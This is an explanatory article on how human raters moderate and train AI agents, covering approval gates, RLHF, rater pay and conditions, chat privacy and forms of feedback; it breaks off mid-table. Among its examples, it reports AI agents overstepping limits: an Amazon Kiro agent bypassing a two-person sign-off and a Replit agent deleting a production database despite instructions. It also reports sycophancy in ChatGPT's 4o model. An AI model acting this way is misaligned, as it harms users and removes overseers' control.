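# Crowdsourced human feedback for moderating and training AI agents

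## What it means to put human raters in the loop of an AI agent

Crowdsourced human feedback for AI agents is the practice of having large numbers of people judge what AI agents do. Companies and online platforms use these judgements for moderation, which means deciding whether to keep a particular piece of an agent's work, and for training, which means changing the agent so that its later work is different. Some of the people are paid specifically to do this, some do it as part of another job, and some volunteer. On the social network X, for example, volunteers decide which AI-written fact-checking notes appear under posts, and Airbnb has had its customer-service workers grade the replies an AI system drafts for them.

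An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as browsing, using software or publishing text, with little step-by-step direction. The term has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and the most important disagreement for human feedback is about supervision. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits the term to systems that work with little or no human oversight, whereas the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree of autonomy". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, treat autonomy as a setting that determines how much the system does between points of human involvement. This view is more useful here because the same model can need approval for every step in one company's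 product and for none in another's.

A rater is a person who judges an agent's work, whether for pay, for another reward or as a volunteer. A rating is any recorded judgement of that work, whether a score, a label, a choice between two outputs or a written criticism. The rater may see either the end product alone or the trajectory, which is the full record of one run, covering the task, what the agent saw, each action and the result.

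### One refund and four places for a person

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's returns policy, issues the refund and writes back to tell her. This set-up resembles the retail half of the well-known test *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where the agent has a policy document, a database of orders, and tools for returns and exchanges, and a language model plays the customer.

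Raters can start work before the shop deploys the agent. They read the agent's practice runs on invented or past complaints, and their ratings become training data. They can take their time because no customer is waiting and no money changes hands. However, they see only the kinds of complaint that somebody thought to include.

People can also step in before an action takes effect. At a human gate, the agent prepares the refund and then waits for a person to approve it. Few designers would put a gate in front of every action, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into tiers by risk and reversibility. Reading the policy would go ahead automatically. A medium-risk action would trigger a notice and perhaps thirty seconds in which to cancel. A costly or irreversible action would wait for explicit approval. It is easy to put the message to the customer in too low a tier,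 since nobody can unsend it.

Approval gates become harder to maintain as runs get longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found human involvement in 87% of individual tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, newcomers turned off manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. These were mostly people supervising their own work, so the percentages may not apply to hired reviewers, but a reviewer with a queue of refunds also has more steps to approve as runs get longer. A gate also works only if the agent can't get around it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, running with an engineer's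 elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

The third opening is during the run, when a person who is watching the agent or responding to an alarm can stop it, redirect it or finish the job by hand. If the customer mentions that the cracked lid cut her hand, the shop will probably want a member of its support staff to take over. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical triggers for a handover: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence on the agent's part. Experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with takeover. The same Claude Code users who gave fewer step-by-step approvals interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Takeover depends on people knowing when to step in, and Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants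 misunderstood when the agent needed them.

Review comes last, after the agent has finished. A rater reads the trajectory, finds that the policy did not cover cracked lids, and flags the refund. The shop may be able to recover the money and send an apology. How much can still be fixed at this stage varies enormously. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business's production database while its instructions forbade any changes, and the founder learned of it only after the data was gone. Wang and colleagues conclude from 695 documented incidents that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company has deployed an agent, not only on the underlying model.

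### Fixing the refund or fixing the agent

When the reviewer flags the bad refund, the shop has to fix both the refund and the agent. Reversing the payment and writing to the customer again is an output correction. It leaves the agent unchanged, so the next customer with a cracked lid may well get the same wrong refund. An agent update, such as further training, changes how the agent handles later work but doesn't correct the first customer's refund.

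Moderation needs a decision on each case, often within minutes, and one careless rater can approve a bad refund. Training can use ratings that arrive weeks later and draws on thousands of them, so isolated mistakes tend to average out, but mistakes that most raters share do not.

A single rating can help both moderate and train an agent, as Airbnb's system shows. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support staff handled more than 5,000 live cases. For each case, the system offered two draft replies. The staff member marked which was better and by how much, decided whether to use it, gave reasons, and noted any policy or document that the system had failed to find. The decision to use a draft determined what the customer received. The same records were then used for retraining, which shortened each retraining cycle from three months to weeks.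 This system is at the cautious end of the range of agents because it only drafts replies, and a person reviews every message before it is sent.

The pilot also gives some evidence that the moderating decision carries information that a preference lacks, since people can apparently prefer one draft to another and still be unwilling to send it. Training on the staff's clearer preferences raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its citation score, which measures overlap with the sources people cited, from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only preferences where the staff had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137, both above the starting point.

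On X the crowd is far larger and unpaid. Community Notes is the network's scheme for attaching corrections and context to posts. Since September 2025 AI writers have been able to propose notes, which volunteers rate alongside notes by humans. A note appears publicly only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful, so the volunteers moderate what the AI writers publish. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the largest AI writer also trained one of its models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Before the first AI writer started work, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed using ratings for both moderation and training, under the name "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback".

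### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes its name from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write a satisfactory formula for scoring a refund conversation, but people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback derives the reward from these choices.

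The process begins with preference pairs. The developer runs the agent twice on the kettle complaint. In run A, the agent checks the policy, asks the customer to confirm that she wants a refund, and then issues it. In run B, it issues the refund immediately. A rater prefers run A. The two runs and the rater's choice form one preference pair. Raters can also produce many pairs at once by ranking outputs, since a ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs.

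The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that takes an output and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works like the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If run A scores 2.5 and run B scores 1.5, the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices. The adjustment is larger if the rater picks B, the less likely choice, than if the rater picks A. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 2.5 has no meaning as an absolute grade.

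A single score fitted to comparisons from many raters blends their preferences. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this score depends on which people the developer asked and how the method weighs them against each other, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference".

In the final stage the developer optimises the agent against the reward model. The agent attempts many tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People need not look at these attempts, which makes the method affordable but also leaves it open to error. The reward model only approximates raters' choices, and an agent optimised strongly enough against it will drift into outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the agent moves away from its starting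 behaviour, and they may collect fresh comparisons on the updated agent and repeat the cycle. A newer alternative, direct preference training, adjusts the agent using the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

### From labelled photographs to whole runs

Paid crowds were already helping to teach machines in the late 2000s. The builders of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to confirm whether a picture showed a given object. These workers judged photographs rather than anything a machine had done.

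In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had raters judge agents' behaviour. The agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The reward model scored every step in a clip, and r_A in the formula was the sum of those scores. To allow for mistakes, the researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted certainty of any choice at 95%. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and the contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

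OpenAI applied the method to language. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's own answers for InstructGPT, the model family described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They agreed with one another in 72.6% of comparisons. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one response, unlike the sequences of actions that the 2017 raters had watched.

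Raters of today's agents must again judge a sequence of actions, now too long for a two-second clip. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, checked runs by customer-support agents on τ-bench. An AI judge, a language model that rates in a person's place, had already marked the suspected errors, so the annotators only had to confirm or reject the marks. That still took about 20 minutes per trajectory, or three trajectories an hour, while a contractor in 2017 could make at least 700 comparisons in the same time. Finding the errors unaided takes longer, and Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of roughly two hours for a trajectory on a popular programming test.

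Besides being long, agent runs are awkward to compare because two good runs on the same complaint can take quite different routes. A run can also reach the right end by a wrong route. Yao and colleagues score their test by checking the final state of the order database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. They concede that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the confirmation that the policy demands. A rater who looks only at the outcome would miss this too. Rating each step separately would catch it but take more time. Hindsight also complicates rating, because the annotators for *Counsel* could see how each run continued, which the agent could not when it chose a step.

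An agent's side effects can be hard for any one person to judge. The customer knows whether she got her money, but someone who knows the shop's rules has to say whether she should have. Neither will notice if the agent also altered another customer's order unless the record shows it. Other consequences fall outside the trajectory. Most raters submit their ratings before anyone knows whether the kettle will come back, the bank will dispute the refund, or the customer will write in again next week.

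## Who the raters are and how their work is organised

No one person can judge every part of an agent's work, so a company that collects ratings has to decide whose knowledge it needs and what to offer those people in return.

General crowd workers take on short tasks that need no specialist training, such as choosing the clearer of two replies. They do it for money, though *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) puts the usual pay for training AI at just a few dollars. In the case of the cracked kettle, a crowd worker can tell whether the agent's message to the customer is polite and easy to follow. Many could probably also judge whether the refund was correct if they had the shop's policy and enough time to read it. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, more than 5,000 people on European platforms answered a survey by the researcher Ter Hoeven, and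 many of them were highly educated. They were often somewhat removed from the ordinary job market, for example because they were migrants or were caring for relatives.

Developers hire experts for questions on which a fluent answer can be wrong in ways a layperson would miss. Coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists do this work, which can pay $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). They find it through brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Micro1 and Outlier. Alongside "generalist raters", Google's suppliers have also hired "super raters", including writers and teachers, whose expertise falls between a layperson's and a specialist's. The super raters reviewed and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying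 to Unionise*.

Support staff who rate while working, as at Airbnb, earn their normal wage. They know the company's rules but can't spend long on a rating while a customer is waiting. Ordinary users aren't paid for clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though they may get a better product later. They know best what they wanted from the agent, but may not notice when a pleasing answer is false. Volunteers, such as those who rate notes on X, give their time to influence what other people see. They choose what to look at, so a company can't rely on them to cover dull or obscure cases.

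### One task in Project Lily

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and a conversation with someone who works on them. It describes a programme, known inside OpenAI as Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Their job is simpler than checking an agent's long run of actions, because they mostly have text to judge.

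A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation. A "user memories summary" may appear above it, describing what that person has used ChatGPT for. The contractor reads the prompt, writes down what she believes the user is asking for, and then rates and criticises a set of responses from ChatGPT.

Suppose a man asks how to tell his sister that he can't lend her money. The contractor might summarise this as a request for a short message that refuses without causing offence. She would then mark down a response that gives him a page of budgeting advice. But if he wanted to discuss whether to refuse at all, she has judged every response against the wrong request. She can't ask him what he meant, which is the main disadvantage of hiring a stranger to rate a conversation.

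In its written guidance, OpenAI asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" and tells contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. The company has a strong reason to do so, since several lawsuits blame the sycophancy of its earlier 4o model in part for users' suicides. Patel (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* that contractors also look out for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it may not claim a human life by opening with "as a chef, I like to" or telling the user that it knows what something is like. It can therefore be kind to the man with the sister about his situation, but it can't pretend to have been through it.

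The contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a high rating from Lily is good evidence that a reply reads well and fits the request but weak evidence that it is true. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often contradict one another. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

Lily is small by industry standards. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors check others' work, and people are fired for using AI to do the job. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with the company's models while its bioweapon filters were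 off for their work.

Microsoft gives its raters much looser criteria. Cox (2026) reports in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that at least hundreds of contractors compare images the Copilot chatbot has edited for users, and that their instructions include "When in doubt go with your first impression". A first impression may well be the right test of whether a picture looks natural. However, many of the requests are sexual, and some involve photographs of real women who may not have consented. Microsoft pays the contractors to judge the quality of the edit, not to flag offensive requests. A contractor who correctly picks the better edit can therefore reward Copilot for carrying out a request it should have refused.

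### Privacy of the people in the conversations

Real conversations are useful to developers because they include requests nobody would have thought to invent for a practice set. They also contain things people would not knowingly tell a contractor, and in some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the contents.

Lily's contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs each conversation through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI says this model can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" and can remove too much or too little when it has limited context, especially in short sequences. Removing a name also does little to protect a person if other details identify them, and the memory summary sometimes includes where in the world the user may live. OpenAI tells contractors to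 escalate any task in which they find personal information, but by then they have read it.

According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. The company may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats.

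An opt-out protects only people who know there is something to opt out of. Tran, Lu and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, higher than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

Whether companies have told users enough is now partly a legal question. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an EU agency, that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI was therefore required to give its users this information from the start, however well it hides their names from contractors. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports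 that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action in the United States, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

### The companies in between

AI developers get much of their rating work through other companies. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals, links Google and Microsoft to 15 suppliers of data work each. Some suppliers are outsourcing firms, such as Appen and Telus Digital, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others are crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of online workers complete work by the task or project. SOMO counts Mercor and Scale AI among these platforms.

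The business has grown quickly. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now also supplies lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI answers. According to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million that January and at most $10 million a year earlier. An annualised figure projects current sales over a full year, so the company had not yet earned that amount. Gross revenue probably includes money the company passes on to its raters.

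Raters' advertised pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, compares median hourly rates on the platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For testing AI systems for safety weaknesses, Handshake advertised $95 and Mercor $50. The table gives the best- and worst-paying platforms in four fields.

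| Field | Highest median advertised rate per hour | Lowest median advertised rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Part of the difference may come from platforms hiring in different countries. An advertisement also leaves out how many hours of work a rater will get and how long she will spend qualifying for it.

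How much Google's raters earn can depend on who employs them. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, which employs some raters directly and takes on others through staffing agencies. Direct hires earned about $28 to $32 an hour, while agency workers received $18 to $22 for the same assignments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors amid clash over working conditions* (2025). The Nation (2025) similarly put agency workers' wages at around two thirds of their colleagues' after the agencies had taken their cut. Raters may have had difficulty finding out about such gaps. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with US labour regulators alleging that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages in its online forums and fired a rater for starting such a discussion (Fortune, 2025).

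In a later dispute over layoffs at GlobalLogic, Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment and working conditions, according to Particle News. But a client that sets the budget and deadline strongly influences both. One worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs.

### What raters earn

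That recollection comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study that the Communications Workers of America carried out with its Alphabet Workers Union branch and TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They included content writers and internet safety evaluators as well as people who rate AI output.

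The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The union also wants to organise these workers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common each problem is among raters beyond the 160 respondents, but the detailed accounts of how the work is run are still informative.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour, far below most expert rates on the job boards, and worked only 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours makes $435 a week, which comes to about $11.76 an hour if she also spends eight unpaid hours waiting. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their effective pay, 73% believed it had fallen below the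 minimum wage at some point.

Many still wanted to keep the job. They valued working from home at hours they chose. 34% reported a disability, and some said they could not work in a conventional workplace because they were ill or caring for a child.

### Conditions that affect the ratings

Time limits threaten the accuracy of ratings more directly than low pay does. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said he was paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, even if he took longer. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback.

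Such time limits would be especially damaging when raters review agent runs. The data scientists who checked customer-support runs for *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes per run, even with the suspected errors already marked. A rater with five minutes would have to skim the trajectory or judge it by the final message, and might skip it altogether. More than 60% of the workers with time limits skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the limit was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If raters avoid the longest tasks, developers will get the fewest careful ratings on the runs where an agent has had the most chances to go wrong.

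Unclear criteria cause errors that extra time would not fix. Only 14% of the respondents found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad or unusable work. The Lily reviewer on more than $50 an hour had the same complaint, so higher pay evidently doesn't solve the problem. When instructions change halfway through a project, two raters may give the same reply different scores because they read different versions. A developer who looks only at the scores could mistake this for a difference in taste.

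Suppliers often save money on training as well. Among the respondents, 26% received no pay for training time and 53% received none for the tests that qualified them for work. Nearly half said that at least several times a week they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Google had earlier encouraged its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge them, but the Communications Workers of America reports that in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This gets more answers rated, but a rater who understands only the introduction to a medical answer may approve it because it is well written.

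Hiring an expert does not guarantee that her opinion will count. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without it had marked down his work. Managers sometimes advised people in this position to raise their average by completing more good tasks, because a proper appeal took too much work. A rater who follows this advice has a reason to give the answer the reviewer expects, even when she knows a better one.

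Sudden removal adds to that pressure. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost three months of work for "violating community guidelines" and returned only after a manager intervened. He concluded that an automated system had flagged him for no good reason. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes another Outlier rater who had earned roughly $20 to $30 when the company suspended the account over an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but would not answer its specific questions.

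Platforms have a reason for secrecy, since a full explanation would help cheats avoid detection next time. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, acknowledges this but objects that secrecy hurts honest workers. It also hurts the developer, because a rater who never learns which of her ratings were wrong will keep making the same mistake. The union's researchers did not compare ratings with correct answers, so the size of the damage from any of these conditions is unknown.

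### Employment status and the new EU rules

A rater's legal position often depends on whether the company treats her as an employee or as self-employed. In the United States, independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injury at work. About a fifth of the union's respondents were independent contractors, and 56% of these received no pay for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Disputes over misclassification depend on whether a company has called someone self-employed while controlling the work as an employer would. A rater in such a dispute could cite fixed time limits and close monitoring as evidence of control.

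The EU has tried to make this easier to prove with its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that the directive creates a presumption that a worker is an employee where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must disprove it. Workers also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. A rater suspended by an automated system could therefore ask for a person to review the case and for reasons she could contest.

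The directive's definition of platform work includes work done online, so it should cover raters on platforms too, although public debate has centred on delivery riders and taxi drivers. Most of these raters cannot yet rely on national law to enforce it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary legislation, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The directive applies to work carried out in the EU, so it does not cover raters in Kenya or Missouri, even if they do the same tasks for the same platform as a rater in Milan.

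## How people rate an agent's work, and where AI judges can replace them

How long a rater needs for one agent run depends mostly on what the developer asks her to record. She might mark the cracked-kettle refund as right or wrong within minutes. Labelling every action takes much longer, and so can recording herself doing the task for the agent to learn from. The table compares six common forms of feedback.

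| Form | What the rater sees | What she records | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The end result, ideally with the whole trajectory | One verdict | Low if she checks only the result | Which step went wrong |
| Comparison | Two runs at the same task | Which is better, and sometimes by how much | Reading two runs | Whether either was acceptable |
| Step labels | Every action in order | Several labels per action | Hours for a long run | Faults outside the chosen categories |
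| Rubric | The trajectory and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion | Writing and testing the criteria | Anything nobody thought to list |
| Written correction | The faulty output or step | What is wrong and what the agent should have done | Expertise and writing time | How often the fault occurs |
| Demonstration | The task and a working computer | Her own actions, with the screen at each point | Doing the whole task, then checking the recording | Mistakes that only the agent would make |

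### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose a rater fails the kettle run because the shop's policy did not allow the refund. The agent may have opened last year's policy, misread the current one, or guessed after its search for the policy returned nothing. The rater records the same "fail" in every case, although the shop would fix an outdated document very differently from a reading mistake.

Training on that verdict also penalises steps that the agent got right. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team and the XLANG Lab on an agent that works a computer by mouse and keyboard, describes one such method. The agent attempts a task several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then gives everything the agent wrote or did in that attempt the same credit or blame. In the kettle run, the correct order lookup would get as much blame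 as the refund. Successful attempts also include the lookup, so its credit and blame should roughly cancel out, but only over many attempts, which the developer has to run. A rater can mark the refund as the faulty step after a single attempt.

Comparisons have a different weakness because they don't show when both runs are wrong. If both issue the forbidden refund, the rater will probably choose the politer one. Airbnb addressed this by also recording whether its support staff used the draft they preferred.

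Raters using a rubric can catch problems that a correct result hides. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people grade successful computer tasks on two scales, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. On the "alignment" scale, a run gets 1 if every action served the user's request and 0.5 if the agent made a minor stray action and later undid it, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. It gets 0 for a lasting change the user did not ask for, such as deleting emails the agent was only supposed to read. An agent that refunded the kettle correctly but also altered another customer's order would pass if judged only on the outcome, but would get 0 for alignment. The "efficiency" scale covers wasted steps.

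Written feedback is the most flexible form. A developer who reads "The policy excludes cracked lids, so offer a replacement part" learns both what went wrong and what to train the agent to do. Sun and colleagues also made raters write the reasons for each verdict, partly to discourage snap judgements. But raters can only write a good correction if they know the right answer, and someone still has to turn the correction into a score or an example before the agent can learn from it.

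### Learning from recorded demonstrations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies to record tasks on their own computers. A program in the background captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers suggested about 200 applications and websites, asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, and rejected any with fewer than five. Checkers graded each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent based on its clarity, diversity and complexity. The published collection has 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps.

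A typical recording contains thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so software first merges them into actions such as clicking a button or typing a sentence. It then pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, the screenshot comes from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already on the button would reveal where to click.

*OpenCUA* did not require perfect recordings. Earlier projects did, which gave agents little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes. In *OpenCUA*, a language model compares the screen before and after each action and flags wrong or redundant steps. The agent does not learn to copy these steps, but it can learn from the reasoning attached to later ones, which mentions the error and how to correct it. A language model also writes this reasoning, because the recordings show what people did but not why.

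The demonstrations were of little use without the reasoning. A model trained only on the recorded actions completed 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, while the finished OpenCUA-72B completed 45.0% on a revised version of the test. The reasoning accounts for only part of this difference, because the researchers also made other changes, including to the mix of training data.

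*Qwen-CUA* builds on this approach. Its annotators completed whole workflows on desktops containing personal files and history, and in specialist software such as the 3D design program Blender. Between training rounds, the developers looked for requests the agent still failed and collected new demonstrations in those areas. They trained a fresh model on the updated collection, then had it practise on tasks that a program could check, from a pool of about 40,000. They kept only tasks that the agent completed in some but not all of eight trial attempts, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts. The agent reached 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 73.3% for the earlier Qwen3.7, though human recordings were only one of many changes behind this gain.

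*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of human demonstrations more directly. Crowdworkers carried out tasks on websites, ticking off each subtask as they went, and reviewers checked the recordings. An AI agent then attempted 2,700 of the same tasks. A model trained on the human runs completed 35.4% of tasks on the WebVoyager test, compared with 53.0% for one trained on the AI runs. On a second test, Online-Mind2Web, they completed 9.0% and 16.8%. Adding 28,000 human runs to 106,000 AI runs barely changed the scores on either test.

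Gupta and colleagues suggest that people are harder to imitate because they explore unfamiliar websites and take detours. The AI agent worked from a structured text description of each page, so it could take more direct routes. It may have had an unfair advantage on WebVoyager, because MolmoWeb's developers filter AI runs with the same judge that scores this test. But the same pattern appears on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge. Developers can apparently do without many human demonstrations for routine web tasks. They probably still need people for software such as Blender, where an agent may lack the knowledge to produce a good example.

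### Labelling every step in *OSWorld-Pro*

In September 2026, Nvidia researchers published one of the most detailed collections of step labels for agents, in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). People labeled agent runs on 305 long computer tasks, such as preparing a quarterly business review as a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. A language model divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people corrected its lists. They skipped any task whose goal scored less than five out of five for clarity and safety.

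For each step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible on the agent's computer, whether the step made visible progress, and whether it completed the subgoal for the first time. This produced 67,264 labels. For example, an agent may have to add a slide to the end of a presentation. If it clicks "New Slide" and the slide appears in the right place, the annotator marks both progress and completion. If the agent then scrolls down to check the slide, the annotator usually marks neither, because checking doesn't normally count as progress.

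The work took 25 annotators and reviewers in five countries more than 5,000 hours. Annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience labelling computer-use agents, and were not allowed to use language models. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. With the reviewers' time included, a run of about 55 steps took over 16 hours on average. By comparison, checking an AI judge's marks for *Counsel* took 20 minutes per run.

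At first, reviewers read the annotator's labels and commented on them. They spotted individual mistakes well but struggled to give thorough feedback on such long runs. The researchers therefore had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's work. The annotation software highlighted the differences, and the reviewer commented on every disputed step. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back to the annotator.

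These blind reviews also show how reliable the labels are. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. Annotators marked about 85% of targeted subgoals as feasible, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 74% of the time. The feasibility kappa of 0.847 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 96% of steps. This agreement is excellent, probably in part because the annotators were experienced and unclear tasks were removed.

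### How AI judges compare with the human reviewers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then gave the same labelling job to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table shows their macro-F1 scores at the highest reasoning setting, with the human reviewers' blind labels for comparison. Macro-F1 scores the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Judge | Overall | Targeted subgoal | Feasibility | Progress | Completion | Cost for all 305 tasks |
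|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
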